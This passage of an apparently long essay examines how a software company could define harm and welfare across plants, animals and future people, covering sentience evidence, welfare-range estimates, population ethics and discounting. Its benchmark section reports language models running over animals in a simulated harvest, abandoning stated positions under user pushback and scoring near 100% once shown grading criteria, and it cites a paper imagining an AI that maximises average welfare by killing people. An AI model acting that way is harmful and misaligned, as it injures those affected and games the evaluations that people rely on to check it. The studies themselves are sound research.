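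Kenneth Goodpaster objected in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that sentience seems to be a means to something else. Animals evolved the capacity for pain because it helps them avoid threats to their lives, so it would be odd if pain mattered morally but the life it helps protect did not. A tree needs water and light whether or not it feels anything. Goodpaster concluded that every living thing deserves some moral consideration, but he left open how much, so his view allows that plants may matter very little. Paul Taylor went further in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a "teleological center of life", meaning that its growth, repair and reproduction all serve its own good, and he denied that humans have greater inherent worth than other organisms.

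Those who think welfare requires sentience can reply that a car needs oil, yet nobody thinks the car has welfare. Taylor answers that a car's needs come from the purposes of the people who make and use it, whereas a tree's needs don't depend on anyone else's purposes. The disagreement is about whether anything can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing, which no experiment could settle.

If B contains all living things, W must be defined for plants. A plant might be worse off if it dies earlier, grows less, catches a disease or leaves fewer offspring than it would have without the release. Biologists can measure all of these, but the measures don't always agree. For example, pruning an apple tree removes healthy branches but may prolong its life. The formula would also become absurdly strict. An update that reminded people to wash their hands would violate it, because soap kills bacteria.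 Taylor offers principles for resolving conflicts between organisms, including a right of self-defence, but the formula includes none.

Ecosystems fit the formula even less well. The conservationist Aldo Leopold proposed judging actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community. Ecologists can count species and weigh biomass, but these measures can conflict. When fertiliser makes algae spread through a lake, the biomass may rise while the number of fish species falls. Helping an ecosystem can also harm the animals in it, as when rangers shoot deer to let a forest regrow. A company that wants to protect ecosystems would do better to write a separate clause, for example about the number of species in a region, than to include both a forest and its deer in B.

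### How far the evidence settles who is sentient

Under Singer's boundary, which the Montréal Declaration also adopts, what belongs in B is partly a scientific question. It is hard to answer because an animal can react to injury without feeling anything. Detection of damage, which biologists call nociception, can trigger a reflex without any experience. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that a reflex wouldn't explain.

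Lynne Sneddon and colleagues reported in 2003 that trout injected in the lips with acid or bee venom rocked from side to side and took much longer to start eating again than control fish. Some rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced these effects. The neuroscientist Brian Key has argued that fish can't feel pain because they lack the cortex that produces it in humans. But birds also lack a layered cortex like ours, and few scientists now doubt that they feel pain.

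For crustaceans, some of the best evidence comes from trade-offs. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to abandon a kind of shell they disliked than one they preferred. A fixed reflex would not have depended on the quality of the shell. A 2021 review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, used eight criteria of this sort and found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs but much less in farmed shrimp, partly because few researchers had studied them. Parliament nevertheless included all decapod crustaceans in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Among insects, bumblebees make a similar trade-off and will put up with a hot feeder if its sugar solution is rich enough.

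The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), which many scientists and philosophers have signed, says there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. It claims only a "realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including insects.

A specification can express uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient as a probability, but not as a "realistic possibility". *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, which tabulates estimates from a project of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, puts the average probability of sentience at 0.45 for salmon, 0.43 for crabs, 0.29 for black soldier flies and 0.08 for silkworms. These figures are very uncertain. For crabs, the estimates run from 0.08 at the 5th percentile to 0.85 at the 95th. A specification can use such probabilities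 in a promise about expected losses, but not in one about "every i in B".

### One hen, three theories of welfare

Even if we knew that hens were sentient, we would still need to know what makes a hen's life go well. Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health or friendship, are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them.

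These theories can give different results for the same animal. Hens blinded by a genetic mutation appear to suffer less from crowding than sighted hens, and the philosopher Paul Thompson has discussed whether it would be better to farm them. Suppose that, in the same crowded shed, a sighted hen has 2 units of pleasure and 6 of pain, and a blind hen has 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain. Both want to eat, drink, nest, perch, dust-bathe and forage, but get only food and water. Of four goods on an objective list (health, working senses, company and natural behaviour), the sighted hen has two and the blind hen has one.

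| Theory | Calculation | Sighted hen | Blind hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain | −4 | −1 |
| Desire-based | Satisfied minus frustrated desires | −2 | −2 |
| Objective list | Number of goods present | 2 | 1 |

The blind hen is better off under hedonism, equally well off under the desire-based theory and worse off under the objective-list theory. The choice of theory also affects which data to collect. How hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest is good evidence of what she wants, but a vet's record of broken bones is more relevant to her health.

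Comparisons between species also depend on the theory of welfare. If the list of goods includes knowledge and achievement, a shrimp can have very few of them, so its welfare can't vary much. If only pleasure and pain count, its welfare might vary more, depending on how intensely it feels them.

### From traits to a welfare range

The most detailed attempt at an exchange rate is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led and which forms the basis of *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), a book he edited. It concerns welfare ranges. A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare a kind of being can have at a time, and the project sets the human range at 1. As Rethink Priorities explains, the estimates essentially compare how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be with how intense a human's can be. The method has five steps:

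1. Assume hedonism, and assume that the greatest pleasure is as intense as the greatest pain.
2. Estimate the probability that each species is sentient.
3. List proxies, traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel. The team used more than 90, including behaviour resembling anxiety and the ability to learn from punishment. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in each of 11 farmed species and judged how likely the species was to have it.
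4. Build several models that turn the traits into a number. The simplest add up the traits a species has. Others count only traits closely connected to pleasure and pain. In one model, simpler animals feel *more* intensely, because they have less thought to dilute the feeling.
5. Run thousands of simulations, combine the results of all the models into a mixture, and multiply by the probability of sentience.

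To illustrate the last step, suppose that an animal has a 50% chance of being sentient and that three equally credible models put its welfare range, if it is sentient, at 0.02, 0.2 and 1.1. Multiplying each figure by one-half gives 0.01, 0.1 and 0.55. The median is 0.1, but the mean is 0.22 because one model's figure is much higher than the others.

*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* contains these results, among others. They already allow for the possibility that the animal isn't sentient:

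| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.512 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.856 | 0.326 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.238 | 1.527 | 0.349 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.449 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.055 | 0.495 | 0.136 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.029 | 1.095 | 0.190 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.014 | 0.215 | 0.044 |

The median for chickens means that the gap between a chicken's best and worst moments is about a third as large as a human's, not that three chickens are worth one human. How much welfare a particular chicken loses depends on how far it falls within its range and for how long.

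The ranking partly reflects which animals scientists have studied. Rethink Priorities is 70% confident that, if pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are all sentient, none has a welfare range more than twice another's. Yet the median for pigs in the table is nine times the median for salmon. Some of the difference comes from the lower probability that fish are sentient, and Fischer's team suspects that much of the rest comes from a shortage of research on fish. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* similarly notes that much of what we know about crustaceans comes from a few studies.

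### A recipe update that replaces chicken with shrimp

Suppose the app suggests recipes, and the update leads users to eat less chicken and more shrimp. If a chicken provides six meals and a shrimp meal takes ten shrimp, 60 shrimp replace each chicken. Over a year, farmers raise a million fewer chickens and 60 million more shrimp.

To keep the calculation simple, assume that both animals live equally long and that both spend their lives equally far below neutral, as a share of their own welfare range. Assume too that it counts as a gain when a bad life never begins. The update then reduces suffering overall if one chicken's range is larger than 60 shrimps' ranges put together. With the chicken at its median of 0.327, the results are as follows, in millions of human welfare ranges:

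| Shrimp's welfare range | Chickens' gain | Shrimps' loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (5th percentile) | 0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 0.029 (median) | 0.33 | 1.74 | −1.41 |
| 0.190 (mean) | 0.33 | 11.40 | −11.07 |
| 1.095 (95th percentile) | 0.33 | 65.70 | −65.37 |

If users swapped one shrimp for each chicken, the update would look good using the median estimates, because a chicken's welfare range is about 11 times a shrimp's. With 60 shrimp for each chicken, it looks bad. But it looks good again if a shrimp's welfare range is below about 0.005, and the published interval extends down to zero. So the company can't tell from these estimates whether the update does good or harm, even though it knows exactly how many of each animal its users eat. The expected effect is clearly negative, though, so a company willing to act on expected values could cancel the update.

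Welfare estimates also depend on their assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare considerations for farmed shrimp* reports that a large percentage of farmed shrimp die before they reach slaughter age, so supplying 60 shrimp to eat requires farming more than 60.

Small changes in diet can affect very large numbers of animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people kill more than 70 billion farm animals and more than 100 billion farmed fish every year, and there are more shrimp alive on farms at any time than any other group of farmed animals.

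### Objections to the numbers

Many people find these welfare ranges far too high for small animals and would prefer to count neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a chicken's about 220 million and a honeybee's about one million. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's would be about 0.003 instead of 0.327, and a bee's would be about 0.00001 instead of 0.071. A shrimp probably has so few neurons that 60 shrimp would count for much less than one chicken, so the recipe update would do good.

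Fischer's team replies that there is little reason to think intensity of feeling increases in proportion to the number of neurons. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Among humans, people with larger brains don't seem to feel more pain. The team still includes neuron counts as one of the models combined to produce the table above. That seems a sensible way to treat a hypothesis that might be right, but someone who is confident in the hypothesis should reject the medians altogether.

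Others object to the assumption of hedonism, since humans may have goods that no shrimp can have. Fischer replies with a thought experiment about a man who has knowledge, friends and achievements but is being severely tortured. His welfare at that moment is surely negative, so the other goods can't outweigh the worst pain. This limits how much hedonism could distort the estimates. Suppose pleasure and pain can change a person's welfare by up to P in either direction, and all other goods and bads can change it by up to G. If G is smaller than P, the full human range, 2P + 2G, is less than twice the hedonist range, 2P. An animal that has only pleasure and pain would then keep more than half of its estimated range relative to the human range. The argument assumes that the different goods add up, which some objective-list theorists would deny. If it's right, dropping hedonism would at most halve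 a shrimp's median, which wouldn't change the sign of the recipe calculation.

A more basic objection is that comparisons between species have no meaning. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and the problem is worse for a shrimp, which can't describe its experiences. One reply is that if an animal's experiences depend on its nervous system, there should be facts about how intense they are, even if they are hard to discover. Another is that people who refuse to compare species still make choices that affect them, such as whether to eat chicken or shrimp.

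Even if the comparison has meaning, an average can depend on the unit. Suppose there is an equal chance that a shrimp's range is one-hundredth of a human's or equal to it. Measured in human ranges, the shrimp's average is 0.505. Measured in shrimp ranges, the human's average is 50.5, which would make a shrimp's range about 0.02 of a human's. Rethink Priorities uses human units. A fair defense of this choice is that we know human pain from our own experience and are uncertain only about the shrimp's. But we may also be uncertain about what makes human pain as intense as it is, in which case neither unit is fixed.

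Nobody knows whether the lives of wild animals contain more good than bad. Many species produce thousands of young, nearly all of which die soon after hatching, though they may feel very little before they die. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in his model and withdrew that general conclusion.

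A common rough estimate is that ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. Even if an average insect's welfare range were only 0.001 of a human's, the combined range of all insects would be more than a million times that of all humans. If the app's update indirectly caused someone to clear a field, the effect on insects could exceed every effect on users, and we wouldn't know whether it was good or bad. A company could make the calculation manageable by restricting B to humans and farmed animals, but it would then have to stop claiming that its promise covers all living beings.

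### Kinds of harm to animals from software

Simon Coghlan, a philosopher with a background in veterinary science, and the law professor Christine Parker published a framework in 2023 for understanding how software harms animals. According to Cosmos, it covers intentional harms, unintentional harms and forgone benefits, and the harms can be direct or indirect.

Intentional harms can be illegal, as when a poacher uses location data from wildlife photographs to find a rhinoceros, or widely accepted, as when a farmer uses monitoring software to keep more hens in a shed. A driverless car causes direct but unintentional harm if it fails to recognise a kangaroo and hits it. Indirect harm can come from a chatbot that leads people to care less about animals, or from the energy that computing uses. Animals miss out on a benefit when, for example, a company could adapt its software to detect disease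 in fish but doesn't.

The last category fits some definitions of harm better than others. Under the counterfactual comparative account, a forgone benefit is a harm, as with Robin's golf clubs. Under an account with a default level of welfare, the fish suffer harm only if they could expect the software. The philosopher Leonie Bossert responded to the framework by pointing to AI's potential to benefit animals. Coghlan and Parker replied that a framework for harms can inform some of our strongest duties to animals and support regulation that aims to prevent serious harm.

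### What language models write about animals

Researchers have begun to measure how language models treat animals. An early benchmark, AnimalHarmBench (2025), combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 generic scenarios, according to *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario had to make sense for every animal, so the benchmark could not include questions about milk or eggs.

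Sentient Futures, which developed the benchmark, later found more serious faults. The scoring penalised answers that might help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, but treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore do well by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law. The second version replaced the old questions with 26 new ones and introduced 13 criteria, such as whether an answer acknowledges evidence of sentience or offers less harmful alternatives. Another language model grades each answer pass or fail on every criterion that applies. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65.

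Some of the criteria are debatable. When Claude Haiku was asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, it chose the boar because wild animals contribute to their ecosystems and are harder to replace. The grader failed this answer for prejudice. A commenter on the announcement objected that species can be a reasonable basis for choosing, for example between an octopus and a shrimp, because it correlates with morally relevant traits. Anyone who uses welfare ranges would have to agree. One of the developers also reported that models can score nearly 100% if they see the grading criteria first.

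High scores may not last, either. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated AI with compassion. It scored 77% on the same benchmark, now called ANIMA, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) adds that standard tests of helpfulness and safety don't detect this kind of loss, so a company could remove a model's concern for animals in a routine update without noticing.

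A model can also recognise speciesism, which is discrimination on the basis of species, without classifying it as wrong. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 speciesist statements, such as one praising a new jacket made of pig skin. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified using animals for fur as wrong more often than using them for meat, much as Western societies do. The 34% figure may not be a fault, since many people who know what speciesism is would also see nothing wrong with the jacket.

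Luong and colleagues tested whether a model keeps to its position when a user argues with it. Their benchmark has 1,088 five-turn conversations. The user begins with an everyday request that doesn't mention welfare, such as advice on a collar that sprays a barking dog with citrus. The user then asks about welfare directly and spends the last three turns pushing back, for instance by claiming that higher standards would ruin farmers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 for keeping to its stated position and Gemini Flash Lite averaged 0.31. Scores were highest for conversations about pets (0.60) and lowest for those about invertebrates (0.40).

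These figures may be unreliable because language models did the scoring. Three experts who rated 40 of the conversations hardly agreed with one another, and the automated scores were on average 0.27 higher than theirs, which is more than half the difference between the best and worst models' scores.

### What language models do to animals in tests

Other benchmarks measure choices instead of opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models booked trips for users who never mentioned animals. In Seville, for example, a model could book a bullfight, a flamenco show or a tour of the cathedral. An agent choosing at random would avoid harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two about 19%.

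The comparison with chance makes the models look worse than the evidence warrants, because the researchers wrote each scenario so that the harmful option most closely matched the user's request. A good human travel agent might have booked it too. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to collect human data. The rate rose by an average of 48 percentage points when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) described a travel company that cares about people, animals and places, and this result is more informative than the comparison with chance.

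*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of instructions. It put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually used two of about 200 units. When the instructions listed morality as one of three things that counted towards the score, individual models ran over the animal in between 0.4% and 98.8% of these encounters. Five of the six models with reasoning switched on stayed below 6%, but all six exceeded 84% when the instructions didn't mention morality. Adding four lines about how the tractor works to the instructions that mentioned morality raised one model's rate from 4% to 39%.

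Hitting a rock used up fuel, and the models almost never did it, so they were able to use the controls. They might treat real animals differently, because no animal suffers in a simulated field, and a model may have detected the simulation even though its instructions told it to act as if the shift were real.

The two tests also rank models differently. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on booking trips and lowest on driving. Models may therefore have no single trait of concern for animals that a specification could refer to. All of these scores measure a model's answers or choices, not the welfare of any animal. Estimating a welfare loss from a score would require knowing how many users ask for such advice, how many follow it, how many animals of each species are affected, and how much welfare each animal loses. The benchmarks provide none of these figures.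 They also count each animal equally or not at all, so running over a mouse counts as much as running over a cow.

### Non-human welfare in the EU's code of practice

Major AI guidelines from governments, companies and standards bodies almost never mention animals, according to a 2026 study by Coghlan, Parker and Lederman cited in the forum post *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*.

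The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mentions "non-human welfare" once, in an appendix to its *Safety & Security Chapter*. The phrase is in a list of example risks that companies will draw on when they compile possible systemic risks from their models. The list doesn't define welfare or specify which non-humans it covers.

One appendix of the code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Risk to non-human welfare isn't among them, so the travel-agent paper by Brazilek and colleagues overstates the code's position when it describes the code as listing that risk as systemic. A risk to animals would count as systemic only if it were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and had a significant impact on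 the EU market. The code is also voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, which would not normally include the developer of a recipe app.

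## Harm and welfare for beings not yet born

Most of the beings the app company's promise covers don't exist yet. Farmers slaughter most chickens within weeks after they hatch, and by the end of the hundred years nearly every person alive will have been born after the release. The formula compares each of these beings with the same being in a world without the update, but most of them would never have existed in that world.

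### People who owe their existence to an app

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to make it famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that egg and sperm cells don't survive long, so a couple who had conceived even seconds later would very probably have had a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

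An app with a billion users has the same kind of influence. It introduces some couples to each other and keeps others up late one night, and its users' habits affect people who have never installed it. The children born as a result have children of their own, and after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without the update. An app that changes when farmers order eggs for hatching likewise changes which chicks exist.

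Suppose Lena is born in 2070 to parents who met because of the update, and her welfare in 2100 is 60. Then W(Lena, 2100 | release) is 60, but W(Lena, 2100 | no release) is undefined because she doesn't exist in that world. The formula of Richens and colleagues has the same problem because her utility under the default action, U(ā, x, y\*), is undefined in any outcome y\* in which she doesn't exist. The problem doesn't arise in their examples because the patients and investors in them exist whatever the agent does.

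The company could try to fill the gap in several ways:

- It could limit B to beings alive on the day of release. The promise would then leave out Lena, as well as nearly every chicken alive a year later.
- It could count non-existence as zero and let B contain everyone who will exist if it releases the update. Lena would then be worse off whenever her welfare fell below zero, so a single bad toothache would violate the promise.
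- It could count non-existence as zero and also include everyone who would have existed without the update. The promise would then fail for every happy person whose birth the update prevented.

The philosopher David Heyd would reject any version that counts non-existence as zero welfare, because he thinks it makes no sense to compare a person's welfare with her never existing.

If the company leaves the gap open, it can do great damage without harming anyone. In one of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But conserving the resources would have changed who met whom and when, so the people living after those two centuries would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the community has made none of them worse off. Many people believe that "what is bad must be bad for someone",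 as Parfit put it, and on that principle the community did nothing wrong. A company whose data centres polluted groundwater for 300 years could make the same defence.

Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem in "wrongful life" cases, where a child with a serious genetic condition sues because doctors failed to warn the parents before conception. Most courts have rejected such claims because, with a warning, the parents would have had a different child. The philosopher David Boonin accepts the equivalent conclusion about depletion, that it isn't wrong. He suggests that it seems wrong only because a low quality of life usually means someone has been made worse off, and we forget that these cases are unusual. But according to the encyclopedia, people who keep the distinction clearly in mind still think the depletion was wrong.

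### Repairs to the definition of harm

One repair is to compare populations instead of individuals. If equally many people exist under either option, we can rank the lives in each from worst to best and compare the lives at each rank. Depletion comes out worse because badly off people take the place of well-off ones. But this gives up what made the formula attractive, which was that it protected each particular user. The company could now offset a user's loss by bringing a happier stranger into existence. The comparison also works only when the numbers are equal, and an update that changes millions of conceptions will almost certainly change the number of people too.

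We could instead compare whoever fits a description, such as "the couple's first child". This keeps the form of the original formula, but the result depends on the description. Suppose that with the update a couple's first child has a welfare of 50 and their second 70, and that without it they would have had a different first child at 60 and a different second child at 40. The update makes "the couple's first child" worse off by 10 and "the couple's happiest child" better off by 10. Parfit's more basic objection was that nothing has happened to the actual first child that would explain why the choice was wrong, since she could not have had a better life.

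Threshold accounts avoid the comparison. On Eduardo Rivera-López's version, bringing a child into existence harms the child if its welfare falls below some normal quality of life, even if the life is worth living. This resembles the default level of welfare that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use. But their definition can't be applied here unchanged, because it also requires that an alternative would have led to a better outcome for the same person. A threshold is convenient for a specification because an observer could check it against the world that actually comes about, though someone has to decide what counts as normal. If the threshold is a welfare level of 50, lowering every future life from 90 to 55 harms nobody. A couple whose child could only ever reach 45 would harm the child by having it, even if the child was glad to be alive.

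Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative account replaces the single threshold with a list of bad states, including pain, disease, disability and death. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar dropped on your head as a gift harms you even though the gold more than makes up for the injury. Such an account seems to imply that having a child always harms the child, since every child eventually dies. Parfit doubted that harm of this kind, where nobody ends up worse off, matters morally.

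The last repair appeals to rights. In James Woodward's example, an airline clerk refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saved the man's life, but it still violated his rights. Similarly, depletion might violate the rights of people who owe their existence to it. Rights would also be easier to specify than welfare. A clause might require, for example, that nobody is born into slavery or into a place where arsenic in the water supply exceeds a given level.

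Parfit replied that we may treat someone who is glad to be alive as having waived such a right, just as we assume that an unconscious patient consents to life-saving surgery. Appealing to rights can also make too many acts count as wrong. If every child has a right not to be born a slave, an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would act wrongly by having a child. A child's right to a good start in life may also conflict with the parents' right to have children. A specification that included both rights without ranking them might be impossible for any program to satisfy in some situations.

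### Total, average and critical-level views

If the company chooses an impersonal comparison, it needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. The table below uses a critical level of 5. A welfare of zero means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Populations, totals and critical-level scores are in billions.

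| Population | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at welfare 80 | 800 | 80 | 750 |
| 10 at 80 and 10 at 60 | 1,400 | 70 | 1,300 |
| 2,000 at 1 | 2,000 | 1 | −8,000 |
| 10 at 80 and 100 at 3 | 1,100 | 10 | 550 |
| 10 at 80 and 1 at −50 | 750 | 68 | 695 |

Each view implies that a different population is best. On the total view, a population of two trillion people whose lives are barely good is better than one of ten billion whose lives are excellent. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his original statement that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth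 living".

The repugnant conclusion is less far-fetched than it sounds once animals are counted. If the ten quintillion insects alive today have lives slightly better than nothing, the total view could favour a world with more insects and fewer people. Comparing outcomes individual by individual may not avoid this. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler ranks outcomes by how much each individual gains or loses, and he finds that this also leads to the repugnant conclusion. In the simplest case, where non-existence counts as zero and all gains and losses have equal weight, their sum is exactly the difference in total welfare between the two outcomes.

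The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion but ranks the second population below the first, even though the ten billion extra people have very good lives and nobody else is worse off. It also implies that adding tormented people improves a world where everyone else is in even greater torment, because doing so raises the average.

The critical-level view in the table rejects the two trillion lives at 1. If those lives were at 6 instead, their score would be 2,000, which is higher than the score of the ten billion excellent lives. The view also ranks adding a billion people in misery (the last population in the table) above adding a hundred billion people whose lives are modestly good (the fourth). Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and the average view has the same fault.

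*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what a powerful AI would do if it maximised total or average welfare. To maximise the total, it would aim for the largest possible population with lives barely worth living. To maximise the average, it would prefer a small population, which it might achieve by methods ranging from birth control to killing people. Killing would raise the average mainly if only people alive at the time were counted, because a victim's lost years usually lower an average taken over everyone who ever lives.

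### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that some of these difficulties have no complete solution. In a series of theorems, he lists conditions that seem hard to deny and shows that no ranking of populations meets them all. Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which has four conditions:

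- **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take a well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough people are at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
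- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that a population P of ten billion people at welfare level 100 satisfies Quality, and that any level up to 3 counts as very low.

1. Raise everyone in P to 101 and add two trillion people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result, Q, is at least as good as P.
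2. Put everyone in Q at 2. By Inequality Aversion, the result, R, is at least as good as Q. (If two trillion extra people aren't enough for this, add more in step 1.)
3. Raise everyone to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, the result, S, is better than R.
4. By Quality, P is at least as good as S.

So S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, Q is at least as good as P, and P is at least as good as S. That would make S better than itself, so every consistent ranking breaks at least one condition. The total view breaks Quality, while the average and critical-level views break Dominance Addition.

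The theorem is easy to escape for anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion, because Quality rules it out. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved another theorem that doesn't assume the repugnant conclusion is false. It keeps Egalitarian Dominance and adds four conditions:

- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Some number of people is large enough that giving all of them excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
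- **Non-Elitism.** Lowering one person's welfare slightly is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level she ends at.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** Some number of lives at some negative level is bad enough that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever else exists, some group of excellent lives and some group of terrible lives are such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

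The total view fails the last condition. It ranks a population of ten billion people at −100 and two trillion at 1 (a total of 1,000 billion) above a population of ten billion people at 80 (a total of 800 billion). Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion, and it is much harder to accept than the original. The average and critical-level views fail Weak Non-Sadism, for the reason shown in the table.

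The proof assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare lie between any two. One could avoid its conclusion by claiming that no series of small steps leads from a barely good life to an excellent one. But then, at some point between them, a slight improvement in one life would matter more than any number of lives at a slightly lower level of welfare.

### A single objective for a machine

Eckersley argues that these theorems matter for engineers. Many machine learning systems have an objective function, which scores every outcome so that the system can rank any two. If the outcomes include different populations, any such ranking must violate one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical care, should not have an objective function in this strict sense.

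He considers several responses. He argues that the paradoxes matter even for today's limited systems, because public agencies already make the same trade-offs on a small scale. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't help if the learned objective is still a complete ranking, and human supervisors' own choices can form the same cycle. With fixed weights on the total and average views, a much larger population made possible by new technology would increase the total until the average hardly affected the ranking.

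Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. One version is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that a system must leave open at least two of the comparisons in a circle like the one above. If it leaves open only whether P is at least as good as S, the other three comparisons still imply that S is better than P, which settles the question.

The other version gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Since the four comparisons can't all be right, their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison has a 25% or greater chance of being wrong. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more of being wrong.

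Keeping this uncertainty in the ranking is more honest than using a complete ranking that nobody fully believes, but it makes a specification harder to use. Suppose the specification requires any choice to be at least as good as the alternative. If the ranking doesn't compare releasing the update with withholding it, both choices fail the requirement. Eckersley suggests that a system in this position could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearer option, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

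A common reply to the theorems is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers agreed in a 2021 statement that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Some of them think the conclusion is true, while others think it is one consideration among many or that it doesn't make sense. The statement shows that many experts would not insist on Quality, though their agreement is not itself an argument. They can respond to the four-condition theorem by giving up that condition. Accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't answer the 2011 theorem, because it doesn't commit anyone to the very repugnant one.

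*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proposes a ranking that avoids both conclusions in its title, but it concedes that no ranking can satisfy every desirable condition. Simon Knutsson, who writes on population ethics, objects to the conditions. He doesn't think some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering, whereas General Non-Extreme Priority requires that it sometimes can. A specification based on his view would avoid the contradiction, but it might count any new life containing suffering as a loss, even if the life was happy overall.

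*Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* suggests another reply: rival theories may recommend the same policy in practice. That is a good reason to cut emissions without waiting for philosophers to agree. The reply would help the app company only if the company knew enough about the update's effects to work out what each theory recommends.

### Discounting

Later generations would cause fewer difficulties for the specification if their welfare counted for less. Economists often give future costs and benefits less weight, using a formula named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey:

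**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the rate at which the weight of an extra dollar of consumption falls each year. The first term, δ, discounts welfare simply because it comes later. The second term, ηg, adjusts for a dollar doing less good for someone who is richer. In it, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If δ is 1%, η is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3%.

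| Yearly rate | Weight of a loss 100 years away | Weight of a loss 500 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.0069 |
| 3% | 0.052 | 0.00000038 |

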